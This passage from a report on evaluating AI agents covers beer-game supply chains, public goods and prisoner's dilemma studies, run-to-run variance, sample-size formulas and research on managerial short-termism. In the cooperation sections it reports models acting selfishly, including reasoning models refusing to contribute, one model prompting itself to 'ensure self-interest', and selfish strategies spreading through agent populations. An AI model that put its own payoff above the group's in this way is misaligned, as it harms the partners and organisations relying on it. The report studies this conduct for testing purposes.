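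The two instructions must be equally specific, because wording can affect the results even when the objective stays the same. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". The new wording doesn't make it any clearer whose costs count, yet GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 33%. The costs of more advanced models hardly changed.

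The two goals must also require different orders, or a selfish agent and a helpful one will behave alike. One way to ensure this is to lower the tested stage's backlog cost from $1.00 to $0.25 a case and leave the other stages' costs unchanged. If its own deliveries are reliable, a selfish stage should then keep enough stock to meet demand only a third of the time (0.25 divided by 0.75) instead of two-thirds. A stage that minimises the total cost should keep more stock, because its customer may still pay $1.00 a week for every case that arrives late.

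As in the test for short-sightedness, programs should run the other stages. In this test, the reason is to prevent weak partners from misreading the agent's orders. Running 32 games of 20 weeks for each of the five messages requires 3,200 replies from the model.

### Games with an open conflict of interest

In the beer game, an agent has to work out how its orders affect others. Economists use simpler games whose rules state how each player's choices affect the others, so a selfish choice is much less likely to come from ignorance. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally.

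*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) describes a game for groups of four. Each player had 100 points and decided whether to contribute them to a shared pool, which was doubled and split equally. A player who contributed 100 points got 50 back, and the other three got 50 each. Everyone finished with 200 points if all four contributed and with 100 if nobody did. The prompt stated no goal. Each model made this decision 100 times. It also played a dictator game, in which it could give any part of its 100 points to a partner who had none.

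| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Contributed to the pool | Average share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

In every pair, the reasoning model contributed less often, although the difference was small for Claude. GPT-4o also contributed less often when it had to reason through 15 steps before deciding, in 33% of trials instead of 96%. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and one set ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", a goal that the researchers' message did not include.

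Li and Shirado also had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds. Within a group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points and still shared in the pool. But groups with more o1 players earned less, averaging 3,932 points with none and 740 with four. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1. As in the beer game, the stronger model did better than its partners and the group did worse, but here the model was given the exact payoffs.

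It is still hard to call o1 selfish. Let $w$ be the weight that a player gives to other people's points, where 0 is pure self-interest and 1 means that everyone's points count equally. Contributing costs the player 50 points and gives the others 150, so it is worthwhile if

$$150\,w>50$$

A player who refuses to contribute to the pool therefore has a $w$ below one-third. In the dictator game, each point given away costs one point and benefits the partner by one, so any player with a $w$ below 1 should give nothing. Yet o1 gave away 42 points on average and usually refused to contribute to the pool, so no single value of $w$ fits both choices. o1 may be following separate habits, such as sharing fairly with a partner who has nothing and giving the textbook answer to a standard dilemma.

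### Rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would pay to keep others cooperative. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. Any tokens they contributed to a shared pool grew by 60% before the players shared them. In each round, agents could join a group whose members each had another 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing one another. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target.

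Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people in an earlier experiment (18.3). GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer. GPT-4o earned 48.1 tokens a round, while o1-mini earned 39.8, about what each player would have got if nobody had contributed.

More reasoning did not always mean less cooperation in these results. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting and o1-preview, another reasoning model, had only one run each, while the others had five. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens and never free-rode, although it had usually refused to contribute in the one-round game of Li and Shirado. A model's behaviour in one such game is therefore weak evidence of a general disposition.

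The agents' explanations don't establish their motives either, because agents can give self-interested reasons for opposite choices. In one example, o1-mini contributed nothing, writing that this would "maximize my own payoff". Llama contributed all its tokens and also cited its own payoff, which it expected to grow along with the pool. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating such behaviour as evidence of intent.

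### Results for newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that some models cooperate very little, but they do not confirm that reasoning is generally the cause. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that included the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both do worse than if they had both cooperated. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

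A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation rates than its reasoning ability did. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with and without extended thinking (39.3% and 39.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate also changed little (between 26% and 29%). The full range of rates may exaggerate the differences between models, because the larger models played only programmed opponents, once each, while the smaller ones also played each other.

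Whether an agent cooperates also depends heavily on how its partner behaves. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent did not. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found the same tendency in Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, whose average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. An agent that refuses to help may therefore be retaliating, and a tester who saw only that refusal could mistake it for selfishness.

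*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of the instruction. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster might destroy everything the players had kept. The researchers varied the probability of this disaster. In games where it was zero, contributing helped nobody, because players never got the pool back.

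The table shows what players paid in these games with no risk. The original message used words such as "must" and "disaster", and the neutral one did not. The last version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Average payment out of 40, with no risk | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own payoff as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
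| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models paid in even though it did no good, so their payments can't have come from concern for the others. Most were paying a fair share of the target (20 units) out of habit. When a single sentence about the goal was added, Haiku and Gemini paid almost nothing. A tester who had seen only one version might have called these two models generous or selfish, depending on which version it was.

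Huynh and colleagues did not test a message that made the group's payoff the goal so, as they point out, they can't tell whether models reacted to the selfish content of the sentence or just to having a clear goal. The four-way experiment would distinguish these explanations because it states both goals equally clearly.

They also found that groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. Qwen seems to have reacted to the round number rather than to what it could gain by not paying. When it played only with copies of itself, it skipped the last payment as often when the group no longer needed it as when the group still did.

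Selfish behaviour can also spread without any change in the individual agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated the spread of successful strategies through a population. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games tested. A company that keeps whichever agents produce the best figures for their own department might get a similar result, even if nobody told an agent to be selfish.

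### Competing for scarce capacity

When a supplier can't fill every order, its customers compete for what is available. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies a simplified form of this problem. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, that has room for between one and six of them. If too many try, the system overloads, and the agents that tried lose a point while those that held back gain one. Otherwise, the scoring is reversed.

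The more sophisticated groups combined different language models, adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses, and in one version formed factions. These groups overloaded the system more often than the simplest group when there was room for fewer than half of the agents. When there was room for more than half, they did best and hardly ever overloaded it.

The title's "increasing intelligence" obscures an advantage the simplest group had. Its agents tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so with one place for seven agents, each tried one time in seven on average. Such a group would be expected to overload the system in about 26% of rounds, while the group with factions did so in 91.5%. The sophisticated agents never saw the capacity or the size of the group, so much of the simple group's success may come from having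 the right ratio built in.

The language models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and each only predicted the next number in a list of past demand. Separate code made the decisions. It compared the forecast with the capacity, adjusted the result for whether the agent was set to tend to follow or oppose its forecast, and then tossed a weighted coin. Johnson mentions that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse still in the same game, but the detailed results are for the small models.

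Johnson stresses that some individuals did very well while the system failed. In the version with factions and one place available, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds. But the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and in an overload only agents that stay away from the resource can win. These winners had therefore stayed away in at least three-quarters of all rounds, so their success does not show that they gained by harming the group.

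### What would count as evidence

To show that an agent is self-interested, a tester has to give it a choice in which it can see that one option costs it less but costs the group as a whole more. The tester also has to check that the agent understands the choice, for example by asking in a separate conversation which option has the lower total cost. The tester still has to observe the decision itself, because several of the models tested by Huynh and colleagues correctly identified the more profitable strategy when asked but didn't change how they played.

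The buffer example can serve as such a test. The supplier saves $2 a week by getting rid of its spare stock, and its customers lose some amount $D$. An agent that gives other stages' costs the weight $w$ should keep the buffer when

$$wD>2$$

The tester raises $D$ step by step and notes the value at which the agent starts to keep the buffer. An agent that does so once $D$ passes $2 has a $w$ of 1. One that waits until $8 has a $w$ of 0.25, so it counts a dollar lost by its customers as 25 cents of its own. In a control version, the supplier pays $D$. An agent that still gets rid of the buffer when $D$ is $8 is making a mistake, because it is hurting itself.

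The meaning of a low $w$ depends on the agent's instructions. If the message told the agent to minimise its own stage's cost, a $w$ near 0 shows that the agent obeyed. If the message gave no goal, a low $w$ shows the agent's default in that situation, which may change with the wording. The best evidence of self-interest would be a low $w$ in an agent that passed the control and was clearly told to minimise the total cost. None of the beer game experiments has tested for this. If an agent's $w$ rises to about 1 as soon as the message asks for the lowest total cost, the agent was only following a narrow instruction, and the company can fix that by rewriting one sentence.

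## Repeating the test to see whether the result holds

Comparing AI agents over three games each can easily put the worse one ahead. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how often this happens with agents that write code. They gave six combinations of agent program and language model the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. They then compared pairs that used the same model, using every possible set of three runs. The combination with the worse overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

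Costs in the beer game also vary a lot. Long and colleagues played the same 25-week game 30 times with each model:

| Model at all four stages | Average total chain cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

With a standard deviation of 45%, the average of three games is typically off from the true average by about 26%. A model can also have a small spread and still play badly. GPT-4o mini had the smallest spread of the models tested, 13%, but its costs were more than twice those of the student teams.

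The human benchmark is shaky for the same reason. GPT-5 mini's 33% saving over people comes from 20-week games, in which its costs averaged 2,142, compared with 3,207 for 11 student teams. (Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920.) But seven of the 11 teams had costs below 2,142, so the model's apparent lead comes from the very high costs of the other four.

### Variation between identical games

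Suppose a tester plays the same game many times with the same customer demand. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that stage $k$ places in week $t$ of game $r$, counting stages upwards from the retailer. Long and colleagues define run-to-run variation as the variance of this order across games:

$$\sigma_{k,t}^2=\mathrm{Var}_r\left(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\right)$$

The ordinary bullwhip effect is variation across the weeks of one game, while this formula measures variation in the same week across different games. A chain can show one without the other. For example, a program that followed the rule from the twelve-week example, which ignores the supply line, would produce the same wild swings in every game, so $\sigma_{k,t}^2$ would be zero.

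Two ratios show whether the variation grows:

$$\Psi_k(t)=\frac{\sigma_{k,t}^2}{\sigma_{k-1,t}^2}\qquad\qquad \Phi_k(t)=\frac{\sigma_{k,t+1}^2}{\sigma_{k,t}^2}$$

If $\Psi_k(t)$ is above 1, orders differ more between games at stage $k$ than at the stage below it. If $\Phi_k(t)$ is above 1, they differ more next week than this week. For example, suppose that in week 10 of four games the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The wholesaler's orders are spread four times as widely around their average, so $\Psi$ is 16. Long and colleagues call growth in these differences, whether from stage to stage or from week to week, "agent bullwhip".

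Both kinds of growth appeared even with Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the three models in the table. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed across the 30 games, but orders varied more at each stage further up the supply chain. Orders within a single stage also varied more between games as the weeks passed. An early difference of a few cases changes a stage's stock, backlog and incoming deliveries, and these figures then appear in the agent's later messages, so agents that started in the same situation are in different ones after a few weeks.

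### Variation from demand and from decisions

Outside an experiment, customer demand differs from one period to another as well. Long and colleagues separate its effect from that of the agents' own decisions with a standard formula, in which $D$ is the whole series of customer purchases:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t})=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\left(E[q_{k,t}\mid D]\right)}_{\text{demand}}+\underbrace{E_D\left[\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t}\mid D)\right]}_{\text{decisions}}$$

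Variation in orders has two parts. The first is how much the average order changes when demand changes, and the second is how much orders differ between games with the same demand. A fixed rule produces only the first, because it always places the same order when given the same figures.

Demand was identical in the 30 games above, so all the differences between them came from the agents' decisions. But demand rose in week 5 of each game, and the agents might order steadily if it never changed. Long and colleagues therefore ran the game again with customers buying four cases every week. Orders still differed between games, slightly at the retailer and more at later stages and in later weeks. The agents caused this variation themselves, as people did when they played Croson and colleagues' game with constant demand.

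A simplified model shows how small random differences can build up. Each stage orders up to a target of $\theta$ times its forecast, and each week the forecast moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the latest order it received. The target also gets a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The decision part of the variance at stage $k$ is then at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(1+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1}\right),\qquad \Gamma=1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

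The 2 is there because an error that adds a case to this week's order takes a case off next week's. $\Gamma$ is the factor by which each stage multiplies the variation it receives from the stage below. With a three-week lead time, $\theta$ is usually 4, and if $\lambda$ is 0.2, $\Gamma$ is about 3.3. A typical error of one case at every stage then produces a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases in the retailer's orders and 10 in the factory's. Language models don't follow this rule, and the mathematical model allows negative orders, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of its effect.

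### Why a majority vote did not help

If agents' mistakes were only random, asking several times should cancel most of them out. Long and colleagues had each agent answer the same message 10 times, and then 100 times, and placed the most common order. Games still differed substantially and included extreme orders. Using the median gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the model has no stable ordering policy and repeats the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that made the same errors every time would play the same bad game. Close votes may also make the games differ. If an agent answers 8 cases 52% of the time and 12 cases 48% of the time, a majority vote of 100 answers still produces an order for 12 in about a third of games. A poor ordering policy could then amplify that difference further up the chain.

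Turning off the model's randomness doesn't solve the problem either. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results varied about as much at zero as at the usual settings. Small rounding differences in the computation can change a word, and everything after it then changes too. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical until one run continued with "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved it.

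### Same customers, different games

Amar found the same instability in *MANGO Arena*, a test from November 2026 that adapts a classroom game about factory management. Its four companies are a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers buy about 12 units per period, give or take 3, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. No company can order more than one lorryload of 60 units at a time.

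Amar tested three small models at low reasoning effort and two scripted policies. The pass-through policy orders whatever the company's customer has just ordered. The order-up-to policy keeps 12 spare units and updates its forecast every period. Each model and policy played two 12-period games with each of three seeds, one normal and one in which a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so games with the same seed have the same customer demand.

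The table shows the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, averaged over the three normal games.

| Players | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Decisions to order nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through policy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Order-up-to policy | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
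| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |

In games with the fire, the supplier's ratio rose to 120 under the order-up-to policy and to between 85 and 179 with the models.

Much of the models' amplification came from ordering in batches. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although its customers bought roughly the same amount every period. Placing an order is free, as in the beer game, so batching saved nothing. The chain's final score, which counts cash and stock, was lower than under the scripted policies in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

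(The agents mostly kept to the rules. The program blocked nine of their 864 decisions, nearly all of them orders that a company couldn't afford. No agent proposed a secret payment in terms that Amar's keyword search could detect.)

Amar then reran the games for DeepSeek and Luna with the same seeds, messages and settings. These are Luna's ratios in the games with a fire, with the first run before the slash and the second after it:

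| Seed | Retailer | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 / 13.6 | 88.6 / 132.6 | 8.0 / 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 / 8.5 | 6.9 / 113.4 | 6.6 / 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 / 14.3 | 83.1 / 52.2 | 94.2 / 28.0 |

With seed 1, the supplier's ratio was 17 times as high in the second run. Because the ratio uses variances, this means the supplier's orders typically swung about four times as far.

Long and colleagues' split between demand and decisions helps explain these numbers. At the retailer, the two runs of each seed are close together but the seeds differ, so most of the variation comes from demand. At the supplier, the three seeds have similar averages (71, 50 and 61) but the two runs of each seed are far apart, so nearly all of the variation comes from the agents' decisions. Three seeds with two runs each allow only a rough estimate, but the pattern matches the growth up the chain that Long and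 colleagues found.

The reruns also changed the conclusions. In the second round, the fire seemed to increase amplification at Luna's factory about sixfold, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round, it had made almost no difference (63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it). In both rounds, though, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through policy at every company, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than the order-up-to policy. Amar ran GLM only once, so nobody knows whether its results would hold.

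### Failed calls that look like decisions

In Amar's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls (requests to the model) and 8 of Luna's failed, and the program recorded each failure as an order of zero and a broken rule. Without a separate record of failures, both the amplification and the number of violations would have looked like the agents' own behaviour.

Luna failed because it had exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, and slowing the program down fixed this. DeepSeek failed because it had reached the maximum length for a reply. Amar tripled that maximum, but seven calls still failed because the model used it all on hidden reasoning and never gave an answer.

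These failures explain little of the batching. DeepSeek ordered nothing in about 124 decisions in the second round, and at most seven of those were failed calls. Failures also can't explain the difference between Luna's two runs in the table above, because none of its calls failed in those games.

### How many games to play

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the number of runs each agent needs:

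$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{g^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $g$ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. With this many runs, a real difference of size $g$ has an 80% chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance. The table applies the formula to the spreads that Long and colleagues measured.

| Standard deviation as a share of average cost | Games per agent to detect a 10% difference | 20% difference | 50% difference |
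|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (GPT-4o mini) | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 26% (Qwen-3 4B) | 108 | 27 | 5 |
| 45% (GPT-5 mini) | 324 | 81 | 13 |

About five games per model would be enough to tell Qwen-3 4B and GPT-5 mini apart. The averages of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick differ by only 99, so telling them apart would take more than 6,000 games per model. A tester should therefore report those two as indistinguishable.

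A tester can play about ten games to estimate $s$, choose $g$ according to what would change the company's decision, and then calculate $n$. The orders within a game affect each other, as they do with human teams, so 30 games give only 30 independent results. The formula also works less well when a few disastrous games dominate the average, so the tester should report the median and the worst game too. The tester should also choose the statistical test in advance, because different tests can give different p-values. When Jiang and colleagues tested whether shared stock data steadied GPT-4.1's orders, comparing averages gave a p-value of 0.067 and comparing ranks gave 0.044.

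Besides giving all agents the same demand series, the tester should have each agent play every series at least twice. Otherwise the tester can't separate the effect of demand from the effect of the agent's decisions. Joo and colleagues had this problem because they recorded only one answer per situation.

The scripted policies should include pass-through, order-up-to and a rule that imitates people. One is not enough, because in Amar's results GLM looks erratic compared with pass-through but fairly ordinary compared with order-up-to. Scripts take very little computing to run, so they can play far more games than the agents. In Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment, a scripted policy that built up a little extra stock after a warning saved 6.3 per game over 1,000 demand series, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 8.1. On the ten series that the AI agents played, the estimated saving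 was 7.8, but the interval ran from a loss of 6.9 to a saving of 26.6, so those ten games alone could not have shown that the policy worked.

### What to vary and what to log

Repeating one message hundreds of times shows only that a result holds for that message. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Describing the same strategic character in a different format cut cooperation from 98% to 23%. Against programmed opponents, the change in format shifted cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points. Playing against each other also magnified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2 agents. A tester should therefore try several equivalent wordings, and not assume that an agent that behaves consistently with programmed partners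 will do so in a chain of other agents.

The log should contain the model's version and settings, every message and reply, and each failed call with its cause and length. It should also include runs that the tester later replaces, and details of the computing set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only an agent's computing resources moved its score on a coding benchmark by 6 percentage points.

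A difference is too small to report as a finding if its confidence interval includes zero or if it disappears in a second batch of games. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, typhoon warnings raised the average cost of the GPT-6.1 Terra chain by 17 per game, but the interval ran from a saving of 9 to an increase of 47, and costs rose on only five of the ten demand series. For the Claude Opus 5.5 chain, the average increase was 62 and costs rose on all ten. This is good evidence that warnings hurt the Opus chain, but the experiment doesn't show whether they helped or hurt the Terra chain.

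## Short-sighted management in real companies

An agent that runs a whole company has to decide about maintenance, research and staff as well as stock. The consequences of these decisions can take years to appear, and human managers often give them too little weight. Some of their reasons depend on things an AI agent doesn't have, such as a career or a shareholding, so a fair comparison has to consider why managers do this as well as how often.

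### What experience teaches a company

A company learns fastest where results come quickly and have an obvious cause. It therefore gets better at what it already does, earns more from it and does more of it, while anything new looks worse by comparison. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that this leads organisations to overlook the distant future, distant parts of the system and their own failures. They call all three myopia, although only the first concerns how far ahead an organisation looks.

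Their example of neglecting the future is Ford, which kept driving down the cost of the Model T. The company became very efficient at making one car, but switching to the Model A was extremely difficult, and Ford had to close its factory for a long time.

Departments are short-sighted when each improves its own results and ignores its effect on the others. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, describe a case in the electronics division of a US carmaker. The division judged supervisors mainly on labour productivity, so they kept large piles of half-finished parts to prevent a breakdown at one machine from idling the next. The piles also hid defects, because a machine could turn out many bad parts before anyone used one. Staff were trying to cut the time a part spent on a single machine from 20 seconds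 to 10, while a sample product took 18 days to get through the factory. When the division worked on total production time instead, the average fell from about 15 days to less than one, and the division no longer needed two of the five new plants it had planned.

Separate departments still have a purpose, according to Levinthal and March. Linking departments closely makes problems easier to notice but harder to trace. If marketing and production change their methods at once, for example, nobody can tell which change helped.

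Companies overlook failures partly because they promote people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky. Suppose 80 managers each launch three products, and every launch has a 50% chance of success. About ten will succeed all three times. If the company promotes those ten, none of its senior managers will have had a failed launch, and they will probably be too confident about the next one. Safety engineers at a nuclear plant can become overconfident in the same way, because they can learn very little about the likelihood of a major accident from years without one.

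Levinthal and March offer a theory of why companies tend to be short-sighted, but they don't measure how much it costs. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a company abandons each new idea before it has had time to work.

### Cutting good investments when nobody is fooled

A manager can also understand the future and still neglect it. Many economists doubted this, because investors should mark down a company that gives up good investments. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers give up such investments when they own few shares or don't understand what determines share prices. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price can have a reason to give them up even if investors are fully rational.

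In his model, investors see a company's earnings this year but can't tell how much will last and how much is luck, so they raise their forecasts when earnings go up. The manager can push up this year's earnings by quietly cutting spending that would have paid off later, such as customer service. The manager cuts the least valuable spending first, so each further dollar added to this year's earnings costs the company more next year.

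Suppose investors require a return of 10%, so that a dollar now is worth $1.10 next year. For every extra dollar the company earns, they expect another 20 cents in each future year, which adds $2 to the company's market value (0.20 divided by 0.10). The manager owns shares and plans to sell 10% of them soon. For each dollar of extra earnings per share, the manager gets that dollar as a dividend and, on average, 20 cents from the higher sale price. Next year's loss falls only on the 90% of shares that the manager keeps. It is therefore worth cutting until the last dollar gained costs the company

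$$\frac{1.10\times1.20}{0.90}\approx\$1.47$$

next year. A manager who planned to keep every share would stop at $1.10. This company gives up investments that would have returned as much as 47%, although its investors would be satisfied with 10%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of the holding that the manager sells, $\alpha$ is the weight that investors give to current earnings and $r$ is the return they require, the manager stops when the cost of the last dollar reaches

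$$\frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha}{r}\right)$$

Investors can work this out too, so they subtract the amount they expect the manager to have added to reported earnings. Ignoring the effects of earlier cuts, suppose a company would earn $100 million without any inflating, but investors expect its manager to add $5 million. If the manager reports $105 million, investors read it as $100 million. If the manager stops inflating and reports $100 million, they read it as $95 million. If investors trusted the manager completely, a report of $105 million would fool them, so that trust could not last either. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The company loses good investments every year, and the manager gains no advantage in the share price.

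The argument applies only to spending that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. They can see a new factory, but not a decision to keep prices low this year to win customers. The argument also depends on current earnings being informative, so a biotechnology start-up with no product yet should face less of this pressure than a mature firm.

Stein supports the model with one suggestive case. From 1980, the chip maker Analog Devices financed small technology firms whose losses did not appear in its own earnings. A change in accounting rules in 1985 made those losses visible, and its annual investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. Its in-house research budget kept growing, so the company had not run out of money for research. But the drop in investment could have had many other causes.

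### What finance executives say they would do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) emailed a survey to members of a financial executives' organisation and handed out paper copies at a conference. They received answers from 401 companies, a response rate of about 10%, and interviewed another 20 executives at length. Most of the results come from the 312 companies they could identify as listed on a stock exchange.

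One question was what the executive's own company might do, within the accounting rules, if it was about to miss its earnings target for the quarter.

| Possible response | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and similar items | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
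| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

In answer to a separate question, 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next.

Another question gives better evidence because it kept the investment the same and changed only the target. It described a project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. When the company could take on the project and still meet analysts' forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When the project would make the company miss the forecast by 10 cents a share, the average fell to 59%.

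Executives wanted to meet targets more for their careers than for their bonuses. About 77% agreed that meeting targets helps management's reputation, but only 40% said it helps employees earn bonuses. One interviewee said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Most thought that missing a target would do more harm than the steps they took to meet it, because a miss could make investors suspect hidden problems and send the share price down.

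The executives were answering questions about hypothetical situations, and only a minority replied, so their answers may not match what companies do. The survey also took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

### Skipping maintenance to meet today's target

Factories can sacrifice future output for current output even without pressure from the stock market. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Repenning and Sterman draw on more than a dozen case studies to explain how. A factory's output depends on how many hours people spend producing and how much they produce per hour. Maintenance and training take hours away from production now but raise or protect output per hour later.

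Suppose a worker spends 32 hours a week producing 10 units an hour and 8 hours on maintenance, for 320 units a week. If the worker stops doing maintenance, output jumps to 400. But if hourly output falls by 5% a month, the worker makes only 310 units a week in the sixth month, fewer than at the start. Resuming maintenance would lower output further for a while, so a manager under pressure is likely to ask for overtime instead. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

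Managers find the trap hard to recognise because the early results mislead them. In one of the article's examples, a manager who thinks the workers are lazy demands more, and each worker spends six more hours a week on production. Two of these come from shorter breaks and four from skipped maintenance and training. The manager sees all six extra hours and concludes that the workers had been slacking. When output falls months later, the manager's obvious response is to demand still more.

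The chemical company Du Pont seems to have fallen into this trap. In 1991 it discovered that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants were running 10% to 15% less of the time. Earlier cuts to planned maintenance had led to breakdowns, which kept mechanics too busy with repairs to do planned maintenance. The company built a game that let staff play through several years of these decisions in a few hours. At plants that adopted the programme, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that didn't, they rose by 7%. Plants weren't randomly assigned to the programme, so better-run plants may have been more likely to join.

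At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. Managers who had played the game expected this and carried on, and the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent $5,000 on a fix that its members had known how to make for eight years, and it saved $1.5 million a year.

Companies stay in the trap because managers underestimate how long skipped maintenance takes to cause problems, and because companies promote people who rescue failing projects over people who prevent failures.

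### How much short-termism costs

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal write in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did. Their evidence is a survey of what executives say they would do, which is weak support for such a large claim.

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, used company accounts to compare listed US companies that just met analysts' earnings forecasts with those that just missed them. Listed US companies report earnings just above forecasts much more often than just below them. Research and development spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met forecasts, and their number of new patents also grew more slowly over the next four years. Their chief executives and finance chiefs earned about 3.6% more and were less likely to leave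 the following year.

Terry states explicitly that these differences are not the effect of meeting a target, because companies choose whether to cut research to meet it, and stronger companies can do so more easily. The comparison is good evidence that some companies make such cuts, but not of how much the cuts cost.

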